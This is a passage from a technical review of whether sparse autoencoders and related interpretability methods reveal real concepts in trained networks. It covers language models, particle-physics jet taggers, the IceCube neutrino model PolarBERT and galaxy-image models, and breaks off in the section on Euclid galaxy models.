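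A random network hasn't learned any concepts, but Heap and colleagues suggest that it may preserve the sparse structure that text already has, since most words are rare. The features they found in random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. Features in later layers covered a wider range of words in the trained models, but not in the random copies.

They recommend random networks as a routine control, which would matter even more when comparing raw with curated training. If a model's inputs are columns such as mass, girth and charge, an untrained network may pass them on nearly intact, and its features will be easy to name. Pixels and detector readings come with fewer ready-made names, so the model with curated inputs could look more legible before it has learned anything.

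The size of the problem probably depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They note that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the way a word is.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which means it could turn by at most about 37 degrees. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. Turning by 37 degrees allows a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so that version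 is less random than it sounds. Even so, the scores make it hard to claim that a good result proves the dictionary found the model's real concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues could check this directly with artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, so SAEs may be poor tools for finding rare phenomena in a telescope's images.

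### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

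Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no close equivalent. So a researcher who trains one SAE and fails to find a concept can't conclude that the model lacks it. TopK SAEs varied more with the seed than an older type that penalises the total size of the scores, and bigger dictionaries overlapped less between runs.

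Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though the model was different and the matching rule looser. Removing features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs badly damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, while removing four times as many of the features that almost never reappeared had little effect.

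The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace. This is the rotation problem on a small scale, in which the data determine a plane but not the axes within it, so each run ends up with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and kept the most stable ones, which gave a more stable dictionary with almost the same reconstruction quality.

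Scientists should be careful about throwing away the unstable features. These fired on 0.18% of words on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and a feature that rarely fires will usually have a small average effect. But in a survey of galaxies, a rarely firing feature could be the one that represents an unknown type of object.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that SAEs recover real, fixed features, starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all the larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. However, the theory requires a suitable K, and nobody knows the right value in advance.

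The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. In one set-up, only 2% of features closely matched those from the large run after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to that of the large run at these sizes, so it can't be used to tell whether the features are still changing.

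### Features that miss their own concept

People usually name a feature by looking at cases where it fires, so they learn little about the cases it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages resembling those that made a feature fire, then counted how often the feature fired on the new passages. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of their new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

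Human judges, who did not know where the passages came from, rated 79% of the passages the feature missed "indistinguishable" from real examples, against 83% of those that had made it fire. The problem affected 6% of features, but that figure may be too low because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of their original sample, including features that fired too rarely. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average.

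One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. In a galaxy model, a "spiral" feature might similarly miss spirals with a central bar. An astronomer could catch this by fitting a linear probe for spirals and looking for galaxies where the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

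### Fifteen dictionaries for one concept

Kendiukhov's audit of AION-1 directly tests whether SAE features give control over a scientific model. Along with an image, AION-1 can receive a mask showing where the survey's software detected objects. When Kendiukhov moved the mask away from the galaxy, the model's brightness estimate collapsed, although the pixels were unchanged. He then tried to reverse the collapse by steering along directions at the sixth of the encoder's twelve blocks, and measured recovery as the share of the collapse that a direction reversed.

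The simplest direction was a difference of averages, the mean activations with correct masks minus the mean with displaced ones. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For the SAEs, Kendiukhov combined the features that fired most selectively when the mask was correct. He trained 15 SAEs with 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 features, of which 16, 32 or 64 were active at once, including extra runs with different random seeds for the middle setting. Every direction had the same length.

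| Steering direction | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAE dictionaries | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference of averages | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 dictionaries did better than the random direction, so their features carry some of the relevant signal. But 13 of them did worse than the difference of averages, which takes a single subtraction. Changing only the seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points, with three dictionaries of 2,048 entries and 32 active recovering 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. The dictionary with the best reconstruction recovered 53.5%, so Kendiukhov could not have used reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, to pick the best dictionary for steering.

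This result covers one concept at one layer of one model. Kendiukhov's main dictionary was also trained on 576,000 activation vectors, about a ninth of the smallest sample that Ghosh and colleagues tried. More data might have made the results more stable. Still, few scientific datasets are as large as the text collections used for language models, and the seed effect is big enough to undermine any study that reports a single dictionary.

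### Are SAEs better at discovery?

Peng and colleagues would expect an SAE to do worse in this kind of comparison. They argue in a 2025 position paper that the negative results on SAEs come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it, so simpler methods can use that knowledge directly. By the data processing inequality, an SAE's output gives a classifier no more information than the SAE's input does. They argue that the positive results come from tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

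If they are right, SAEs are useful where probes are weakest, which is in finding concepts nobody has thought of. Researchers can't fit a probe for such a concept, but an SAE will at least list candidates. Models trained on raw data are therefore hard to study without SAEs or something like them.

But discovery is also where the failures of SAEs do the most harm, because a new concept has no labels that could expose a bad feature. The researcher has only the feature itself, which might come from the network's random structure or from axes that vary with the random seed. Causal checks help by showing that a direction affects the output, but they don't show that it is the right unit, as the editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs show.

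Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't specify it beforehand, though it may be familiar once found. They define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. An alien concept would have no such description, and it would look much like a feature that mixes several concepts because the dictionary is poor. If an expert can't name a feature, that is weak evidence of an alien concept unless the feature also recurs across seeds and changes the output in a consistent way.

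### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Suppose a team trains one model on galaxy images and another on a catalogue made from those images. Experts can name 60% of the first model's SAE features and 75% of the second's. The difference in training data might explain the gap, but the team would need to rule out several other explanations.

The two models should learn from the same galaxies, with the same training target and architectures as similar as possible. The architectures can't match fully, because images need a different first stage from catalogue columns. If Olah is right that legibility changes with capability, the team should compare models of equal accuracy, but the image model may need more training to reach the same accuracy. The best option is to compare them twice, once at equal accuracy and once at equal compute. The team should also train each model several times to see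 how much legibility varies when the data stay the same.

The SAEs need the same dictionary size and K, and the same number of training activations, taken from the same galaxies and from layers at a similar depth. Each SAE needs training runs with several seeds. The team should then repeat the procedure on untrained copies of both models, and count only the improvement over those copies as something the models learned.

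Labels can also favour one model. If astronomers calculated a galaxy's mass from the same catalogue columns that the second model receives, that model has an advantage on any test involving mass. Independent measurements, such as masses from spectra that neither model saw, would be fairer. The experts who name the features shouldn't know which model each one comes from, and they should test the names on new galaxies.

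The percentage of features that experts can name is a doubtful measure of legibility, because it depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A larger SAE can split one broad concept into ten narrow features, all of them easy to name. A better measure would be how much of its performance the model keeps when the team removes every feature that the experts couldn't name.

The team may also want to look for features that only the image model has. Barez and colleagues warn that methods for comparing two models can falsely report such features, sometimes because both models represent the same thing along different directions. Before calling a feature unique to raw-data training, the team would have to train a probe to look for it in the other model, using the feature's values as labels.

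## What do networks learn from particle collision data, and can physicists read it?

Particle physicists can compare training on raw and curated data more fairly than most scientists can, because they have long classified jets with hand-made observables, now also use networks that take less processed data, and can simulate as many labeled jets as they need. Most studies of what these networks learn are about jets, though a few recent ones examine models whose inputs are closer to raw detector output.

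### Jets and jet tagging

Quarks and gluons never reach a detector alone. A quark that leaves a collision at high energy radiates gluons, which produce more quarks and gluons, and all of them end up bound inside longer-lived particles that fly off in roughly the same direction. This spray is called a jet. Heavier particles can also produce jets. A W boson often decays into two quarks, and if it was moving fast, the two sprays overlap and form one jet with two dense cores, called prongs. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, so its jet has three prongs if the W boson then decays into two quarks. A jet from a single light quark or gluon typically has one prong.

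Jet tagging means working out what kind of particle started a jet. The answer is always probabilistic. For example, gluons radiate more than quarks do, so their jets tend to contain more particles, but plenty of quark jets contain many particles too.

Physicists have designed many observables for this job. One is a jet's mass, which they compute from the energies and momenta of its particles. For a jet from a W boson, it is usually near 80.4 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass). N-subjettiness measures how closely a jet's particles cluster around N axes. Energy correlation functions multiply the momenta of particles, in pairs or larger groups, by the angles between them and add up the products. Ratios of these sums vary with the number of prongs.

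Physicists can instead give a network low-level inputs, either a list of the jet's particles or a "jet image", a grid whose cells each record the energy deposited there. Networks with these inputs usually tag jets better than the observables do. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, but it doesn't show whether physicists could name the extra information the networks use.

### Translating an image network into observables

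In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) studied this problem for W bosons. They simulated five million jets, half from W bosons and half from light quarks or gluons, and turned each into an image of 32 × 32 cells. A convolutional network given the images reached an AUC of 0.9531. A small network given six well-known observables of the same jets reached 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is tiny, but about nine times its statistical uncertainty.

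They looked for a seventh observable that would make the small network's decisions more like the image network's, without examining the image network's activations. To measure how similar two classifiers' decisions are, they defined the average decision ordering (ADO). It is the fraction of all pairs of one signal jet and one background jet that both classifiers put in the same order, whether or not that order is correct. An ADO of 1 means the classifiers order every pair the same way, and 0.5 means their orderings are unrelated.

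Suppose there are two W jets, A and B, and two background jets, C and D, which makes four pairs of one W jet and one background jet. Each classifier scores every jet, and a higher score means the jet looks more like a W jet.

| Pair | Image network's scores | Observables' scores | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | No |
| A and D | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | Yes |
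| B and C | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.7 | No |
| B and D | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes |

The image network ranks the W jet higher in three of the four pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. The observables also rank three pairs correctly, so they have the same AUC. But each gets a different pair wrong, so they agree on only two of the four. The ADO of 0.5 reflects this disagreement, which the AUCs alone don't show.

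To find the seventh observable, Faucett and colleagues collected pairs that the image network and the six observables ordered differently. They then tested 7,545 candidates on these disputed pairs and picked the one that agreed most often with the image network. The candidates were energy flow polynomials, a large family of sums built from the momenta of a jet's cells and the angles between them. The winner was

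Σ zᵢ² zⱼ² zₖ² zₗ² √(θᵢⱼ θⱼₖ θᵢₖ θᵢₗ),

where zᵢ is cell i's share of the jet's momentum, θᵢⱼ is the angle between cells i and j, and the sum runs over all choices of four cells. If any two of cells i, j and k coincide, the angle between them is zero and the term vanishes. A jet whose energy lies in just two directions therefore scores zero, so the observable measures departures from a two-prong shape. Squaring the momentum shares emphasises energetic particles. A particle with 50% of the momentum counts 100 times as much as one with 5%, where without the squares it would count ten times as much.

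With this seventh observable, the small network's AUC rose to 0.9528, which matches the image network within the uncertainties. The observable is physically sensible, but earlier studies of W jets had overlooked it, perhaps because theorists tend to avoid quantities like it. If a particle with half the jet's momentum splits into two equal particles flying side by side, the sum of the squared shares drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Standard calculations can't reliably predict quantities that change in this way. The best candidate without this problem ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

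More than one of the candidate quantities could explain the image network's advantage. The third-ranked candidate was the number of particles in the jet (strictly, of cells with energy in them), which physicists have used for years. It agreed with the image network on 62.05% of the disputed pairs, compared with 62.07% for the top-ranked candidate, and gave an AUC of 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that one can improve the tagger by better describing either W jets or the quark and gluon background. Their method doesn't show which of these the image network does.

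A second search started with only the jet's mass and momentum and added one polynomial at a time. Seven polynomials were enough to reach 0.9528 again, but they were mostly unlike the observables physicists had developed for W jets. The first three were all of the type that theorists avoid. So two quite different lists of named quantities can match the same network.

#### The pairs that still disagree

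With a seventh observable, the small network matched the image network's AUC, but the average decision ordering (ADO) between them stayed at 0.971, meaning they still ordered about 3% of signal-background pairs differently.

That is large relative to the image network's total error, which is only 4.7% of pairs. When the two classifiers disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right, and because their AUCs are nearly equal, each must be right about half the time. So roughly three in ten of the image network's mistakes are on pairs that the seven observables order correctly, and vice versa. The observables match the network's accuracy but don't reproduce its decisions, so a physicist who studied them would still misjudge which jets the network gets wrong.

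Faucett and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign that the observables miss some of the information the image network uses. Some of the disagreement could also be noise from training, since two copies of that network with different random starting weights would probably order some pairs differently too. In their study, a network given 488 named quantities reached an AUC of 0.9535, slightly better than the image network, but still ordered 2.2% of pairs differently, which is hard to explain by missing information alone.

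The image network was still useful as a guide. When the search for observables used the true labels instead of the network's decisions, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like background jets, so a search guided by labels wastes effort on pairs that no classifier could order correctly. In this case, training on low-level data helped physicists find human-readable quantities they would otherwise have missed.

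### Five directions in a quark–gluon network

Vent and colleagues examined the activations of their network, ParticleNet-Lite, which receives up to 100 particles per jet and combines them into 64 numbers. Its last layers use these numbers to classify the jet as started by a quark or a gluon. A new classifier trained on just the first five PCA directions of these numbers matched the full network's AUC of 0.902.

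They compared each direction with standard observables and found that the first tracks the number of particles. The match improved when they added a measure of how varied the particle types are,

S = −Σ fⱼ log fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the fraction of the jet's particles that are of type j. A jet of photons only has S = 0, and a jet that is half photons and half charged hadrons (particles made of quarks) has S = 0.69. The second direction tracks how widely the jet's energy spreads around its axis, once the effect of particle number has been removed. The third tracks how evenly the particles share the momentum.

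| Direction | Closest description | AUC alone, Pythia jets | AUC alone, Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number and variety of particles | 0.879 | 0.641 |
| 2 | Radial spread | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| 3 | Evenness of momentum sharing | 0.575 | 0.780 |
| 4 | None found | 0.611 | 0.756 |
| 5 | Share of energy in charged particles | 0.549 | 0.563 |

Pythia and Herwig are widely used programs that simulate collisions. They use the same basic theory but different models of how quarks and gluons turn into ordinary particles. The main analysis used jets simulated with Pythia.

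The names only partly describe the directions. The first direction alone gives an AUC of 0.879, while a classifier given the number and variety of particles reaches 0.849, so the direction contains information that its name doesn't cover. The name for the third direction came from trying various combinations of observables and subtracting the parts that particle number and spread could explain, and even then the match was moderate. The unnamed fourth direction separates quarks from gluons better on its own than the third does, although removing it from the set of five lowers the AUC only from 0.901 to 0.898.

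Vent and colleagues applied the directions they had found with Pythia jets to Herwig jets. All five together gave an AUC of 0.829, almost the same as the 0.831 from directions fitted to Herwig jets, and the researchers conclude that the directions are fairly universal. But the first direction went from by far the most useful to one of the least useful, and the second and third became much more useful. Together, the five directions seem to capture much the same information for both simulators, but a name given to one direction using Pythia jets may not hold for Herwig jets.

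They also checked that their interpretation did not depend on PCA. A second network compressed the 64 numbers into three, which it had to keep uncorrelated, and these gave an AUC of 0.902. The three numbers differed in order and sign across ten training runs. Once aligned, the numbers tracked similar observables each time, though one varied more than the others.

#### A formula for the tagger

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The program that Vent and colleagues used keeps a population of formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and favours those that are both accurate and short. For a classifier that sees only the number of particles n, one of the formulas it found was

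score ≈ tanh(850.9/n²),

where a score near 1 means a quark. A jet with 20 particles scores 0.97, and one with 50 scores 0.33. This formula has an AUC of 0.839.

They then allowed seven observables. The best formula used five of them and reached an AUC of 0.874, the same as the neural network it imitated. However, that network was a small one trained on the seven observables, not ParticleNet-Lite. Its inputs were already in human terms, so physicists can learn little from the formula about the 64 numbers inside ParticleNet-Lite. Five repeats of the search produced five formulas that look nothing alike but have the same AUC, so a physicist shouldn't read much into the form of any one of them.

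When all the classifiers were trained on Pythia jets and tested on Herwig jets, the low-level network, ParticleNet-Lite, fell from 0.902 to 0.804, and the formula fell from 0.874 to 0.801. The network's lead shrank from 0.028 to 0.003, so most of what it had learned beyond the named observables was apparently of little use outside the simulator that produced its training data. Some of that unnamed information may therefore be about Pythia rather than about quarks and gluons. Nobody knows which simulator matches real collisions more closely in these details, so an advantage physicists can't interpret is a reason for caution.

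#### A warning about Shapley values

Physicists often explain taggers with Shapley values, which divide a classifier's output among its input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature's value becomes known, over all combinations of other features that might already be known. To compute it, the standard method fills in the unknown features with values drawn at random from other jets, as if the features were independent.

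Jet observables are strongly correlated, so random filling produces jets that could hardly exist, such as a very narrow jet with a very large number of particles. Vent and colleagues found that a small girth, which is typical of quark jets, got Shapley values that pointed towards gluons. The classifier was working properly. It had learned that a jet that is narrow despite having many particles is probably a gluon jet, and the random filling made it apply this rule where it didn't belong. The problem went away for jet width when they replaced the girth with a ratio that is nearly independent of particle number. In other tests, adding more correlated observables changed which one ranked as most important.

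*Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which such feature rankings also varied a lot between network architectures. Feature rankings are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned, even when every feature has a clear name.

Results from other jet tasks also suggest that networks often rediscover what physicists already use. Wetzel and colleagues describe a network trained to remove the background from jets in heavy-ion collisions. Symbolic regression showed that it had learned to approximate an existing algorithm based on the number of particles.

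### A circuit that finds top quarks

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested which parts of a network are responsible for its classifications. They trained a small version of the Particle Transformer to separate top-quark jets from light-quark and gluon jets, using 200,000 simulated jets. The network has 16 attention heads across four layers. An attention head updates the description of each particle using information from the others, and calculates how much weight to give each pair.

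The network's inputs are what physicists call low-level, since they describe single particles. But the attention heads also receive four quantities for each pair of particles: the angle between them, their relative transverse momentum, how unevenly they share momentum, and their combined mass. Physicists chose these because they matter in the theory of jets, so the architecture includes some human concepts.

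#### Six heads out of sixteen

Rai and Ganguly found the important heads by switching off one at a time and measuring how much the network's confidence in top jets fell. When they kept the six most important heads and switched off the other ten, the AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953, or 97.3% of its original value.

The percentage makes the result look better than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The share of misordered pairs more than doubled, from 2.1% to 4.7%. A control of 200 random sets of six heads had an average AUC of 0.869, but eight of those sets did at least as well as the chosen six. The network has a lot of redundancy, and the chosen six are one of several good subsets.

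They then used a form of activation patching to assign roles to the heads. They mixed up the particles of different jets, ran the network on the result, and replaced one head's output with its output on the original jet. Of the six heads, they describe one in the first layer as the main source of information, another in that layer as a secondary source, three in the second layer as relays, and one in the fourth as a readout.

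The evidence for the heads' roles is weaker than the evidence for which heads are important. Patching works best when the corrupted input clearly changes the network's answer. Here the average confidence in "top" was 0.021 on the original jets and 0.089 on the corrupted ones, a difference of only 0.068, in the unexpected direction. The averages for top jets and background jets are about six units apart. The reported effects were calculated by dividing by this small difference of 0.068. A second way of corrupting the jets gave the same pattern of positive and negative effects, which is reassuring, but the patching used only one of five trained networks.

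#### Two prongs or three?

A top jet has three prongs, so in theory the observables to use are those that respond to three-prong structure. Rai and Ganguly fitted linear probes for several standard observables at each layer and found that the network encodes two-prong observables better than three-prong ones.

| Observable | Sensitive to | Probe R² before the first attention layer | Best probe R² |
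|---|---|---|---|
| C₂ | Two prongs | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| D₂ | Two prongs | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| N₃ | Three prongs | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| C₃ | Three prongs | 0.303 | 0.672 |
| τ₃₂ | Three prongs | 0.310 | 0.581 |

The first four observables are built from energy correlations, and τ₃₂ is a ratio of N-subjettiness values. Rai and Ganguly think the network has learned a shortcut. A top jet contains a W boson that decays into two quarks, and this heavy pair is easier to recognise than the whole three-part decay. Several of the six heads give most weight to pairs of particles with a large combined mass, which is consistent with detecting the W boson.

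If this is right, physicists can understand the network's strategy, though it differs from the textbook one. But the probes alone can't establish this interpretation. The two-prong observables were already much easier to decode before the first attention layer, so the final ranking partly reflects what is easy to compute from the inputs. Ranking the observables by improvement reverses the order, with R² rising by 0.43 for N₃, 0.37 for C₃, 0.28 for C₂ and 0.21 for D₂, although C₂ had less room to improve. An untrained copy of the network would be a useful control.

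In four of the six attention heads, the attention weights differed more between top jets and background jets for pairs that contribute to three-prong structure than for pairs that contribute to two-prong structure. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-prong information to choose pairs but pass on mainly two-prong information. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing the two-prong information and checking whether the tagger fails.

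The most important head is also the hardest to interpret. With the other 15 switched off, it gives an AUC of 0.868. It attends mostly to pairs of particles that are close together and have little combined mass, which are not the pairs that distinguish a top jet. Rai and Ganguly propose that it summarises the soft radiation in a jet so that later heads can pick out the hard structure against it. For now this is a guess based on correlations.

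The network also clearly shows the rotation problem. Its own final readout, applied to the activations after the fourth layer, had an AUC of 0.111, far worse than guessing. A new linear probe on the same activations reached 0.977. The activations already contained the information, but in a direction that the final readout wasn't aligned with, and the next layer rotated it into alignment. Anyone who had relied on the readout would have concluded that the first four layers learned nothing useful.

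#### What these networks never saw

All the jets in the three studies came from simulators that encode existing theory, and none of the networks received detector hits. Faucett and colleagues started from calorimeter cells, but they grouped them into jets and discarded the faint parts before making the images. The other two networks received lists of particles, which are already a human concept.

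Like probes, these studies are also biased towards familiar quantities, because each compared the network with observables that physicists had defined or could easily build. The small set of interpretable directions in jet taggers is therefore good evidence that networks trained on particle lists can be largely interpretable, but much weaker evidence about networks trained on data from before particles are reconstructed.

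### Starting from detector hits

*Hits to Higgs* (Caron, Moskvitina and colleagues, 2025) skips the reconstruction step. Its network, Higgsformer, takes the positions of about 10,000 hits in the innermost part of a simulated detector and predicts whether the collision produced a Higgs boson along with a pair of top quarks, or only the top quarks. For comparison, the paper also trains a Particle Transformer on the same kinds of simulated collision after reconstruction software has reduced each one to about ten objects, such as jets.

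The larger version of Higgsformer reached an AUC of 0.855. The network given reconstructed objects scored between 0.852 and 0.952, depending on how efficiently the software was assumed to recognise jets from bottom quarks. Curated inputs were therefore as good or better in this test, although Higgsformer was still improving with more data when the other network had levelled off. Higgsformer had to learn from raw hits what the reconstruction software already contains, with only 38,000 collisions for training. Caron and colleagues also gave the larger version some help from a human concept by training it to predict a standard measure of the collision's total transverse momentum as a second target, to encourage more physically meaningful features.

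The paper's only check on what the network learned was to remove one hit at a time and measure how much the result changed. In 72 of 98 collisions, hits from the Higgs boson's decay products mattered more on average than other hits. When the network was trained on 8,000 collisions instead of 38,000, this was true in only 51 of 98, about as many as expected by chance. The network evidently learns to use the relevant hits, but the test doesn't show whether it internally represents anything like a track, a jet or a bottom quark.

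Such concepts would need careful testing, as a study of another type of detector shows. In *Sparse Methods for Vector Embeddings of TPC Data*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2025) used raw signals from a time projection chamber, which records the tracks of charged particles in a gas. Even a network with random weights arranged the events in a useful way, and training on data from one chamber improved the results on another. Untrained networks are therefore as useful a control here as for language models.

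No published study appears to test for named concepts inside a collider model trained directly on detector hits. Papers on related models describe the same gap. *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching* (2026) presents a network that generates realistic collisions. The paper leaves open whether the network has learned physics or only reproduced statistics, because answering that requires studying its internals. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC*, which deals with the search for unexpected kinds of collision, calls the structure of learned representations an open research direction.

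### A neutrino telescope in the ice

The closest evidence comes from outside collider physics. IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole, consists of light sensors frozen deep in the ice. When a neutrino hits an atom there, it produces charged particles, which give off faint light that the sensors record as pulses. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to PolarBERT, a foundation model for IceCube. They believe this is the first use of a sparse autoencoder on a foundation model in particle physics.

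PolarBERT receives up to 127 pulses per event. Each pulse has a time, an amount of charge, a sensor number and a flag that marks less reliable signals. No software has reconstructed particles or tracks, so these inputs are much closer to the instrument than a list of jet particles, though they too are simulated. Researchers first trained the model to identify hidden sensors and predict the event's total charge, then to predict the neutrino's direction using the true directions from the simulation.

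#### A few named features among 1,024

The model summarises each event in 256 numbers. The SAE rewrote these using a dictionary of 1,024 features, with about 16 active at a time, and lost very little information. Replacing the original numbers with the SAE's reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average summary replaced them.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues named a feature only if it matched a concept on new events and still matched when they compared only events with similar brightness, numbers of pulses and directions. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts they tested, and three met both criteria. The clearest responds to bright events that consist mostly of reliable pulses, the second to clean events more generally, and the third to events dominated by less reliable pulses. They also found a feature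 for depth in the detector, with an AUC of 0.986, in a separate SAE on an early layer.

The bright-and-clean feature had a counterpart in all four SAEs trained with different random seeds, and it passed every check in three of them. The feature for less reliable pulses passed in only one. The concepts that survived mostly describe the recording rather than the neutrino, which fits the argument that models trained on nearly raw instrument data will represent the instrument.

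IceCube physicists distinguish long tracks of light from compact bursts because different kinds of interaction produce them. Linear probes recovered measures of this shape with R² between 0.46 and 0.65, so shape at least partly passes the decoding test. No single SAE feature passed the tests for it, so it fails the single-direction test, as jet flavour did in the particle-flow network.

#### Named but not used

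Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the named features to predict direction, and found that it barely does. Removing the bright-and-clean feature changed the error by 0.034 degrees, hardly more than the 0.024 degrees from removing unrelated features. Removing a family of 194 features that respond to clean events also had almost no effect in three of the four SAEs.

To see what the prediction depends on, they calculated how much it changes when the 256 numbers change slightly in each direction. One direction accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and they found almost the same direction in a separate sample of events. That direction matched none of the named features and was only weakly aligned with probes for charge, reliability, error and the neutrino's angle from the vertical.

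This activation direction is the best candidate so far for an important one that physicists can't name, but it probably doesn't represent a single concept. It accounted for none of the sensitivity in a typical event, and the high total came from a minority of very sensitive events. Pushing the activations along it changed the model's predicted direction differently from event to event, whereas a concept should have a more consistent effect. The model may compute its predicted directions in a distributed way that doesn't break down into single quantities.

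The named features did matter for a different task. The researchers froze the model and trained a small network on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the error in direction. Removing the bright-and-clean feature raised the predicted error by about 36%, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. This makes physical sense because a bright, clean event should be easier to reconstruct. Whether a concept passes the test of use therefore depends on which output is tested, and a foundation model can have many outputs.

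Even for this task, the names cover only part of what the model has learned. A linear probe on all 256 numbers separated the events with the largest errors from those with the smallest with an AUC of 0.925, while a classifier given five standard quantities, including the number of pulses and the total charge, reached 0.787. The rest of the information is spread over many directions, and nobody has described it in physical terms.

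We can't attribute all of this to the raw inputs. The model had to predict total charge in its first stage of training, which could explain why brightness is easy to find in it. A probe for total charge had an R² of 0.997 after that stage and 0.960 after training on directions, so charge became slightly harder to recover once the model no longer had to predict it. There is also no PolarBERT trained on reconstructed tracks and energies for comparison, so the many unmatched features could be due to the raw pulses, the limits of the SAE or too short a list of test concepts.

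## What do galaxy models learn from images, from volunteers' labels and from catalogues?

Astronomers can compare kinds of training data slightly better than IceCube physicists can. They have two models of images from the same telescope, one trained on volunteers' labels and the other on the images alone. They also have a model that receives both a galaxy's pixels and its catalogue entries, so a researcher can make the two disagree and see which one the model's answer follows.

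### Two models of Euclid images

The European space telescope Euclid has released images of millions of galaxies, too many for astronomers to sort by eye. Volunteers for the citizen-science project Galaxy Zoo help by answering a tree of questions about some of them. They first choose whether the galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc. Depending on their answer, they may then be asked whether the disc is edge-on or how many spiral arms the galaxy has. They can also report that the picture shows an artefact. The share of volunteers who choose an answer serves as the label.

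*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) studies two networks that learned from such images. Zoobot learned to predict the volunteers' votes, first on about a million galaxies from four other telescopes and then on 170,000 from Euclid. The second network, a masked autoencoder, learned without votes from 3 million Euclid images. Wu and Walmsley cut each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, hid 90% of the patches and trained the network to fill them in. An informal survey of their colleagues suggested that it became better at this than professional astronomers.

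Both networks take pixels as inputs, so the volunteers' concepts enter through Zoobot's training targets. Wu and Walmsley found that Zoobot's features matched the volunteers' categories less well than those of the network trained by reconstruction. This is the opposite of what we should see if labels favour one set of axes and reconstruction does not.

### Scoring features against the volunteers' labels

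The researchers trained an SAE on each network's activations. They computed each SAE feature's rank correlation with each of 46 Galaxy Zoo labels and used the largest absolute value as the feature's score. For example, a feature whose strongest correlation was −0.45, with smoothness, would score 0.45. They then averaged the scores of the features that fired most often, and did the same for the leading PCA directions.

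| Directions scored | Zoobot (trained on votes) | Masked autoencoder (trained on images) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 from PCA | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| Top 5 SAE features | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| First 64 from PCA | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Top 64 SAE features | 0.296 | 0.523 |

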